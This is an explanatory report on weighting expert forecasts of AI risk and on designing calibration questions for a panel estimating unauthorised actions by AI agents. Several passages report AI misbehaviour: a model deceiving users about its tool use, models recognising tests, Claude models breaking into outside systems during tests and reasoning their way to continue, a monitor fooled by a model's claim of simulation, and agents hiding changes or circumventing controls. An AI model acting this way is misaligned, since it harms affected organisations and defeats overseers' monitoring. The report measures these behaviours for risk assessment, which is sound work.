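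The published example uses simulated data and does not compare the weighted estimates with equally weighted ones or with actual attacks, so it offers no evidence that the weights improved the estimates. The design also uses questions about quantities to weight judgements about single events, as an AI panel might have to. An expert who gives sensible ranges for ransomware counts may still be poor at judging whether an event has a 5% or a 1% chance of happening.

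Redondo and colleagues add a check that needs no known answers. In their example, an expert gives a 5% probability of a harmful attack when a scan finds no infected devices, and 25% when 1% of devices are infected. Their model fits a curve through these two points, which implies about 68% when 2% are infected. The analyst then asks the expert for that probability too, and revisits the earlier judgements if the answer is far from 68%. SaferAI could have used a similar check on the expert who gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability, by asking whether the expert meant to do so.

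## Forecasts about AI that have since been checked

Performance weights can improve an estimate of AI risk only if forecasters differ in skill, the better ones stay better, and skill on questions with known answers carries over to the target questions. The panels on ransomware, epidemics and other AI harms cannot yet test these conditions on their own estimates. But since 2022 several groups have forecast AI's test scores, its revenue and how much it helps novices in the laboratory, and many of the outcomes are now known.

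### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions covered events two or three years away, and others covered events as far off as 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

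Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. An analyst with these scores could have excluded the public with confidence, but would have had little reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts. Individuals within each group probably differed more than the group averages did.

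Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change would score well on such questions but would be no use for judging how likely a catastrophe is.

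Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. The median was only slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, and no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The similar overall scores conceal a large difference on AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

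| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

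The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. A general tendency to expect little change can therefore look like skill or a lack of skill, depending on which questions the analyst scores.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The groups disagreed much more about long-run risks, which the tournament was mainly meant to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI.

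The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Performance weights would have raised the risk estimates if the more accurate forecasters had also been more worried.

The effect of such a correlation on a weighted average is easy to calculate. The weighted average differs from the simple one by

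r × c × s

where s is the standard deviation of the experts' estimates, c is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the average weight, and r is the correlation between weights and estimates. Suppose 20 experts put the risk of some disaster at 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their weights are as concentrated as if only four of them counted equally. Then c is 2, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise the estimate by 6 points, to 16%.

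With no underlying correlation, the weights make no difference on average. But on any one panel of 20, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.23 in either direction, which would move the estimate by almost 5 points, to about 5% or 15%. Applying performance weights to a question like this would mostly add noise.

A weak relationship could also produce a correlation near zero. Even with all 169 participants, each correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.15. Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and that noise pushes any observed correlation towards zero.

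According to the tournament's original report, quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. This is a more basic reason why near-term accuracy is of so little help in judging their long-run forecasts. If two people make the same predictions for 2024 and different ones for 2100, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right about 2100. Better scoring or more questions of the same kind would not help. The analyst would need near-term questions on which the two camps disagree, which may be hard to find if their real dispute is about what happens after AI overtakes people.

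The weighted estimates also depend on which score sets the weights. Participants predicted each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The institute was testing this skill as a possible early sign of reliability on long-range questions. Weights based on it would have lowered the risk estimates, while weights based on accuracy about real events would have left them roughly unchanged.

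An analyst might instead score only the AI questions, since AI was the main subject of disagreement. As a rough illustration, each group can count as one forecaster, weighted by the product of the probabilities it gave to the four AI outcomes in the table. The experts then get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, and the combined estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 19.8%, compared with 14.5% under equal weights.

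That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but they were not. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all three benchmark scores and probably helped with the Olympiad. If the four outcomes count as only one independent question, the experts' advantage falls from 65 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and the combined risk estimate falls to 17.1%. Scoring the groups on hydrogen or carbon capture would have moved the estimate towards the superforecasters' 9%.

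The participants were also unusual. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on existential risk. The relationship between accuracy and worry might differ in another sample.

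Direct evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares forecasts by how far ahead people made them, but the data had too many confounding factors to support a confident conclusion. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

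### Benchmarks and their consequences

A larger survey asked about shorter-term progress. AI Digest, a website about AI, invited people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and 421 did so. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

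| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
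| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, though some of them had an easier task because they saw updated figures after a new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They underestimated revenue, which was almost twice what they expected, and overestimated the rise in public concern, which barely changed. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that people who can predict benchmark scores can also predict AI's effects. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

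In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the tournament, weighting forecasters by these scores would not have settled the longer-run disagreement.

Three more questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rose from medium to high, which the median forecaster had thought 30% likely. A model could be rated high if it gave meaningful help with such weapons to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could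 do this so soon.

A company's rating is its own judgement of what a model could do. It doesn't measure whether novices actually achieve more with the model's help. Forecasters also got that question wrong, but in the opposite direction.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

In 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work for eight weeks with minimal instructions. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, all steps in reconstructing a virus from scratch. One group had internet access, and the other also had several language models from the summer of 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed.

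Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
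| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to both results, mainly because they expected few novices to succeed under any conditions. On the effect of AI, which is what a risk model needs, they were hardly better than the virologists. Their medians imply that AI would add 8 percentage points to the success rate, doubling it, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of 10 points, or a third. Differences between medians may not match what any one person expected. All three groups' median forecasts were too high, and the virologists, who know the work best, overestimated novices the most.

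The results correspond to about five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. If the true rate without AI were 12%, as the median forecaster predicted, a group of that size would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the low count may be due to chance rather than a bad forecast. The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. Even if the true rate with AI were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer successes would occur only about once in 250 trials.

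The ranking of the three groups of forecasters is less certain than the error they shared. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they resampled the forecasters many times, the order held in more than 75% of the samples, which they call robust. That seems generous, since the order could have been different in nearly a quarter of them.

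### What the trial did to the risk estimates

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The change is small given how badly the median forecaster had misjudged AI's help, but the forecasters had never thought the trial was closely connected to the risk of an outbreak. Their median estimate of that risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices in a later trial succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. By these estimates, a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would only about double the risk, because much else has to happen before a novice can cause an outbreak.

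Parry and colleagues also did something very close to performance weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that rewards quantiles for being both accurate and informative, and looked separately at the best fifth, who were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. In effect, this gave those 15 people equal weight and everyone else zero.

| Group | Median risk before the results | Median risk after the results |
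|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Selecting the forecasters who best predicted the trial cut the risk estimate by 40% to 50%. That could matter to a regulator, but the forecasters differed from one another by much more. A quarter of the full sample had initially put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The middle half of the accurate group still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so predicting the trial well evidently did not lead people to agree on the risk.

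It is also doubtful that the lower estimate is better. The 12 scored questions came from one trial, in which surprisingly few novices succeeded, and that result probably decided many of the answers. Anyone inclined to give low numbers would do well on this test and would also give a low probability of an outbreak. The selected group's estimate might be lower because its members know more, or because the test happened to favor people who expected few novices to succeed.

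The tournament makes the second explanation more plausible. In 2022, superforecasters gave lower probabilities of AI progress than experts did and were less accurate. In 2025, they again gave lower forecasts, this time for the trial, and were more accurate. A consistent tendency to expect less from technology would produce both results without any change in skill. An analyst would therefore reduce their weight after scoring them on benchmarks but increase it after scoring them on the trial.

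Forecasters' errors about biology as a whole show the same split between AI's capabilities and their effects. Respondents to the institute's earlier epidemic survey expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, and the trial's forecasters overestimated how much a novice could do with AI's knowledge of laboratory work. Skill in predicting AI's capabilities would therefore be a poor guide to skill in predicting their effects.

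After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their forecasts and agreed more closely. Their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because the 2025 trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and similar forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve.

### The institute's continuing panel

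The institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Because the experts disagree this much, weighting their forecasts could change the results considerably.

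Some of the forecasts for the end of 2026 have already turned out too low. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared them with what had happened so far in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% a year early. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that level by July.

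The panel underestimated the pace of AI progress even over a few weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

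The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem during the year at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

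These comparisons use group medians and one member's answers, but performance weighting requires a score for each member. Even with those scores, weighting could do little about an error that nearly everyone shared. Adjusting the whole panel's forecasts would help more, provided the error stayed in the same direction.

A few forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, with predictions for each year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. A panel that included such people alongside the superforecasters would have had forecasts above and below the actual outcomes, and on those questions a simple average would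 have cancelled some of the error. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Alexander argues that AI is an anomaly where techniques that work in other fields break down, but adds that some experts see no problem. Their view is reasonable to the extent that the forecasting errors are related. Faster progress since 2024 would raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a dozen low forecasts may all reflect the same underestimate of that progress. But the tournament's forecasts from 2022 were also too low, so a single unlucky guess about the recent trend is a less convincing explanation.

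Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, which improves their forecasts but makes weights based on past scores less reliable. Todd reports being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and correcting for this by the end of the year. The superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, but by spring 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. An analyst who had given the superforecasters less weight for expecting progress to be too slow would now be reducing the influence of the group that expects faster progress.

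In May and June 2026, the panel moved on to questions for which a regulator might want performance weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050. The panel's benchmark scores could help identify members who have kept up with AI's capabilities, but the laboratory trial gives little reason to expect those members to be the best at predicting such harm.

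## Calibration questions for an AI panel: design and pitfalls

Scoring AI experts on benchmark forecasts will favour different people from scoring them on a laboratory trial. Whoever chooses the calibration questions therefore has a lot of influence over whose estimates count, and needs reasons for the choice that the panel can accept in advance.

### What makes a good question

Hanea and Nane argue that calibration questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, because there is no reason to think that skill at one task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A panel that will estimate how often AI agents fail is therefore best tested on other failure rates, rather than on the release dates of future models.

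Hanea and Nane also warn against questions that test memory. They want questions that make experts weigh several uncertainties together, as the target questions do. For instance, an agent's failure rate depends on what users ask for, which permissions they grant and how the agent reacts when something blocks it.

A calibration question is either a prediction, whose answer becomes known after the session, or a retrodiction, whose answer already exists but hasn't been seen by the experts. Either kind can come from the same field as the target or from an adjacent one. Hanea and Nane consider same-field predictions the most desirable and adjacent-field retrodictions a last resort. In practice, most panels use same-field retrodictions or adjacent-field predictions.

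An example from oyster farming applies well to AI. A parasite had begun to infect an oyster species that was new to it, and nobody had data on the combination. The analysts instead asked calibration questions about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Analysts could likewise ask an AI panel about the same agent in a different job, or a different agent in the same job.

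Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a panel with up to 35 target questions, based on experience rather than studies. Critics of the method would want far more. Williams and colleagues, who compared the Classical Model with SHELF, cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. No panel could answer that many, so an analyst can at most hope to identify experts who are much worse than the rest.

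### Where the answers could come from

Developers measure many failure rates that outsiders never see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. The researchers took the openings of real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use.

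Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2.

A panel could answer the same 20 questions, but experts who had seen the previous model's rates might do well just by repeating them. For nine of the 20 categories, the old rate predicted the new one better than the simulation did. An analyst can show every expert the old rates, so that the questions test judgement about what will change. Each question also has to specify how the answer will be measured, because the published rates depend on an AI grader and leave out business customers and coding agents.

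Safety test results are easier to obtain but less relevant, because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test and misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Questions about test results are therefore adjacent at best when the target concerns real use.

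Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, make many attempts, so their success rate is easy to score. Uplift trials also produce clear percentages, but they take months, and one surprise can affect every answer, as happened in the 2025 laboratory trial. A panel should probably take only one or two questions from each trial. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that results of both kinds each apply to only one model and soon become obsolete.

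An incident count depends on which records were searched. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but had missed some in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

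An expert who answered "three" would have been right in July and wrong in September. The answer also depends on the unit, because one of the four incidents consisted of four separate test runs, making seven runs in total. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, but it later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A question about incidents "caused by misalignment" would therefore also have had different answers in July and September.

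Nobody can turn such a count into a rate without knowing what it covers. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 runs included. Counts of misuse can also be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that stopped the filters from blocking the contractor chats also stopped Anthropic from recording flagged ones.

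Threat-intelligence and police statistics are biased towards what victims report and investigators notice, but the analyst can still score a question about what a named source will publish by a fixed date. For example, the FBI received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, according to Anterola and colleagues, and next year's count will be just as definite. A question about the world's true losses could not be scored, because nobody will ever know the answer. An expert may do well on a question about published figures by understanding how people report crime, which is useful only if the target depends on reporting too. Questions about all attacks are also safer than questions about AI-assisted ones, because investigators often cannot tell whether AI played a part.

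### A panel on unauthorised actions by agents

Suppose a company runs a popular AI agent that writes code, handles files and sends messages. The company asks a panel to estimate in how many of every million sessions next year the agent will take a serious unauthorised action.

The experts need to have the same event in mind. A session could begin when a user assigns a task and end when the agent or the user stops work on it. An action could count as unauthorised if neither the user nor the company's rules allowed it, and as serious if it exposed private data, gave the agent access to someone else's account, or did damage that took more than an hour to repair. A session with five serious unauthorised actions would count once. The question would cover whichever version of the agent is running, so a new release in June would not invalidate it.

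Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes some subtle failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and proposes that developers measure similar ones. A developer would have to decide in advance which of these count as serious. Two reviewers could then judge each case independently, without knowing what the panel had predicted.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, gives the rate of unauthorised data transfers as below 0.0002% of completions, or fewer than two per million. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce dozens in one session. At 50 completions a session, this limit would allow almost 100 affected sessions per million. A published upper limit also can't be the answer to a calibration question,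 because for most experts it doesn't show which bin the true value falls in.

### Turning a yes-or-no failure into a rate

In any one session, the agent either takes a serious unauthorised action or doesn't, so a single session says almost nothing about an expert's estimate. Over many sessions, the failures add up to a rate:

rate per million = 1,000,000 × k / N

Suppose an expert gives quantiles of 4, 15 and 60 per million for last quarter's failure rate, and the audit found k = 180 sessions with a failure among the N = 9 million it checked. The true rate was 20 per million, which falls between her median and her 95% quantile, so the analyst adds one to her count for the third bin and scores her in the usual way.

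This works only if the audit covers enough sessions. At a true rate of 10 per million, an audit of 100,000 sessions would find one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Even an expert who knew the true rate would look badly calibrated on such questions. Her 5% quantile for the measured rate would be zero, and the scoring rule puts a measured rate equal to that quantile in the lowest bin, so it would land there 37% of the time instead of 5%. With 10 million sessions, the expected count would be 100 and the problem would almost disappear.

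Hanea and Nane describe the same difficulty with a question about how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one can only give zero as a lower quantile, but a 5% quantile of zero would strictly mean a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. They suggest helping experts to think in relative frequencies when percentages are very small. Experts also need practice with the units, because an unfamiliar scale can leave an expert with zero weight, as happened on the motor neurone disease panel. An AI panel should use one unit, such as sessions per million, wherever it can and include it in the practice questions.

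Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoid rates of zero by adding half a case to each count:

adjusted rate = (k + ½) / (N + 1)

With the adjustment, no failures in 100,000 sessions becomes a rate of five per million. This is useful for calculating how far off a forecast was, but for calibration it would replace a lack of evidence with a number that depends mostly on the size of the audit. It's better to drop a question if the expected count is very small, before anyone sees the experts' answers.

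No company can have people read millions of sessions, so auditors would rely on monitoring software to pick out suspicious ones. Suppose the software flags 400 of 10 million sessions and reviewers confirm 120 failures, or 12 per million. They also read 100,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random and find one more failure. This suggests that the software missed about 10 per million, which raises the estimated total to 22 per million. But because the estimate of missed failures rests on a single case, the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from about 12.5 to 59 per million. An expert's answer could fall in a different bin depending on whether the reviewers found that case.

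Monitors may also miss the worst failures more often than ordinary ones. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on its incidents, the monitor missed the incident that most concerned the company because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. A panel can avoid some of this difficulty by estimating how many cases a specified audit will confirm. The company then needs a separate estimate of how many the audit will miss.

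### Twelve possible questions

The panel could answer questions like these. Someone is already collecting the answers, or could collect them, and each question would need definitions as detailed as those for the target question.

| Type | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same field, prediction | 1. In the month after the agent's next update, in how many sessions per million will it delete data that the user told it to keep? | Company's audit |
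| Same field, prediction | 2. In that month, in how many sessions per million will it use a password or access key that nobody gave it for the task? | Company's audit |
| Same field, prediction | 3. Next quarter, in how many sessions per million will another company's customer-service agent issue a refund without permission? | Other company's audit |
| Same field, prediction | 4. Next quarter, in how many sessions per million will a user stop the agent during an action it had no permission to take? | Company's logs |
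| Same field, retrodiction | 5. Last quarter, in how many sessions per million did the agent send a message outside the user's organisation without approval? | Company's unpublished audit |
| Same field, retrodiction | 6. Last quarter, in how many sessions per million did the agent hide a change to code or records from the user? | Company's unpublished audit |
| Same field, retrodiction | 7. When a security control blocked the agent last quarter, in what percentage of sessions did it try to get round the control? | Company's unpublished logs |
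| Same field, retrodiction | 8. What percentage of last quarter's monitoring alerts did reviewers confirm as unauthorised actions? | Company's unpublished reviews |
| Adjacent field, prediction | 9. In the next outside red-team test, what percentage of attempts to hijack the agent through text hidden in a web page will succeed? | Testers' report |
| Adjacent field, prediction | 10. In an uplift trial due to report next month, what percentage of novices with AI will complete a simulated break-in? | Trial report |
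| Adjacent field, retrodiction | 11. In how many of every million changes to the company's systems last year did human engineers delete data by mistake? | Company's incident records |
| Adjacent field, retrodiction | 12. In what percentage of the break-ins that a security firm investigated last quarter did the attackers use stolen passwords? | Firm's unpublished statistics |

The list has 12 questions, three fewer than Hanea and Nane recommend. The analyst should base the other three on failures of other companies' agents, since more questions about the same agent would raise the design effect and add little independent evidence.

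Jackson and colleagues note that a model's capabilities tend to rise together, so a set of questions about AI can easily become a test of one belief about how fast AI will improve. On this list, better models would probably delete fewer files by mistake (question 1) but help more novices complete the break-in (question 10). They would have little effect on human engineers' mistakes last year (question 11).

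The analyst can also tell the experts how capable the new model is, so that they only have to estimate how often such a model fails. Asking for the ratio between two agents' failure rates in the same month would also remove much of the common trend. But Hanea and Nane advise against asking for ratios when experts normally think about the quantities separately, because the unfamiliar format makes the questions harder.

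### From common failures to catastrophes

Suppose the panel does well on these questions and estimates 20 serious unauthorised actions per million sessions. A billion sessions a year would then produce 20,000 such actions. The expected number of billion-dollar disasters also depends on what share of these actions leads to one. If the share is one in 10,000, we should expect two disasters a year, and if it is one in 100 million, one every 5,000 years. None of the twelve questions tests whether an expert can judge which share is closer to the truth. The two shares differ by a factor of 10,000, so an error of a factor of two in the panel's estimate would hardly matter by comparison.

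Catastrophes may also have different causes from common failures. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. They had also told the models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access, although they did. The company's earlier tests had never given a model both mixed signals about whether its environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. An expert who knew exactly how often Claude deletes files by mistake could still have had no reason to expect these break-ins.

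Running more sessions helps, but even a large audit can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, and an audit would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Analysts can partly remedy this by asking about failures of increasing severity: any unauthorised action, one that takes an hour to repair, one that costs $10,000 and one that costs $1 million. If the experts' ranges become too narrow or their medians too low as severity rises, the analyst has good reason to distrust their estimates for failures costing $1 billion. Good calibration at every level would be mildly encouraging. But there will be no recorded failures to count long before costs reach $1 billion, so the last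 part of the extrapolation remains untested.

Experts also can't estimate the probability of something that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones, and proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while another estimates their probability and cost. The idea comes from a US terrorism-insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The paper's model supports keeping the two teams independent. This seems sensible for an AI panel too, because someone who has spent weeks making a scenario convincing may begin to find it likely. Separate teams can widen the range of events the panel considers, but they don't show which experts are good at assigning probabilities to those events.

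### Keeping the test fair

Experts can look up the answers to some calibration questions, or ask an AI system to find them. One reason to prefer predictions, such as the result of next month's audit, is that they avoid this problem. For retrodictions, Hanea and Nane recommend that each expert answer in the facilitator's presence, by video call if necessary. The experts can then finish the target questions in their own time. The briefing papers also need checking, because a report that helps with the target questions may contain the answers to the calibration questions.

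AI tools create a further problem even when the answers to the calibration questions can't be looked up. If an expert uses a language model on those questions, her score reflects both her own judgment and the model's help. If she then answers the target questions alone, the score doesn't measure how well she estimates without the model. The simplest rule is to allow the same tools for both sets of questions and to record who used them.

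Many people who know AI agents well work for a developer, own shares in one or receive its research grants. They may also have seen the audit. Hanea and Nane mention consent forms on which experts disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to understate risk. An employee could answer the calibration questions honestly, earn a high weight and then give a deliberately low estimate for the target question. This is easier when the calibration questions are retrodictions, because experts can recognise many of them. Predictions look more like target questions, so mixing predictions and target questions in random order makes it harder for experts to answer only the calibration questions honestly.

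The analyst should also calculate the result without the people who have a stake in it. If an employee with 40% of the weight estimates 2 failures per million and the others' weighted average is 20, the panel's weighted average is 12.8. Leaving out the employee raises it to 20. Readers should see both figures, since the employee may be biased but may also know something the others don't.

A developer that supplies all the questions could choose those its own staff find easy, and even an honest choice could favour optimists or sceptics about AI progress. One remedy is for each side to propose questions and for an independent analyst to draw a fixed number of each type at random from the full list. Before anyone answers, the analyst should publish the list, including the questions left out, and the rule for weighting the experts. Afterwards, the analyst can recalculate the weights without each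 group's questions to see how much those questions change them.

Questions sometimes turn out to be ambiguous, as two did on the blood-safety panel. A reviewer who hasn't seen the experts' scores should decide whether to drop such questions. Hanea and Nane also recommend publishing every question and its type, so that readers can judge how similar the calibration questions were to the target questions.

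### Finding experts and keeping them

Few people understand both AI agents and the harm those agents might cause. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, but the experts at the workshop they describe thought meaningful estimates required people who understand both. Hanea and Nane exclude from the panel anyone who helps write the calibration questions, which would be a serious loss to a panel as small as SaferAI's. A company can reduce the loss by giving that job to staff who have already seen the audit, since they couldn't take the test anyway. An independent analyst would then choose from the questions they write.

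Another option is to divide the problem. Engineers who run agents could estimate how often serious unauthorised actions happen, and people who investigate security breaches could estimate how much those actions cost. Each group would need its own calibration questions, and the analyst would have to make sure both groups meant the same thing by "serious". Dividing the problem makes recruitment easier, but doubles the work of finding questions and may hide connections between frequency and cost.

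Some experts may refuse to be scored, perhaps because they have a reputation to protect. The analyst should explain the scoring in the invitation and offer to publish the results under code numbers. Someone who still refuses can help write scenarios or explain the evidence to the panel. Giving that person an average weight would be unfair to those who took the test, and would give anyone who expected to do badly a reason to refuse. If several important experts refuse, the analyst could instead invite them all to an equally weighted panel where the test is optional.

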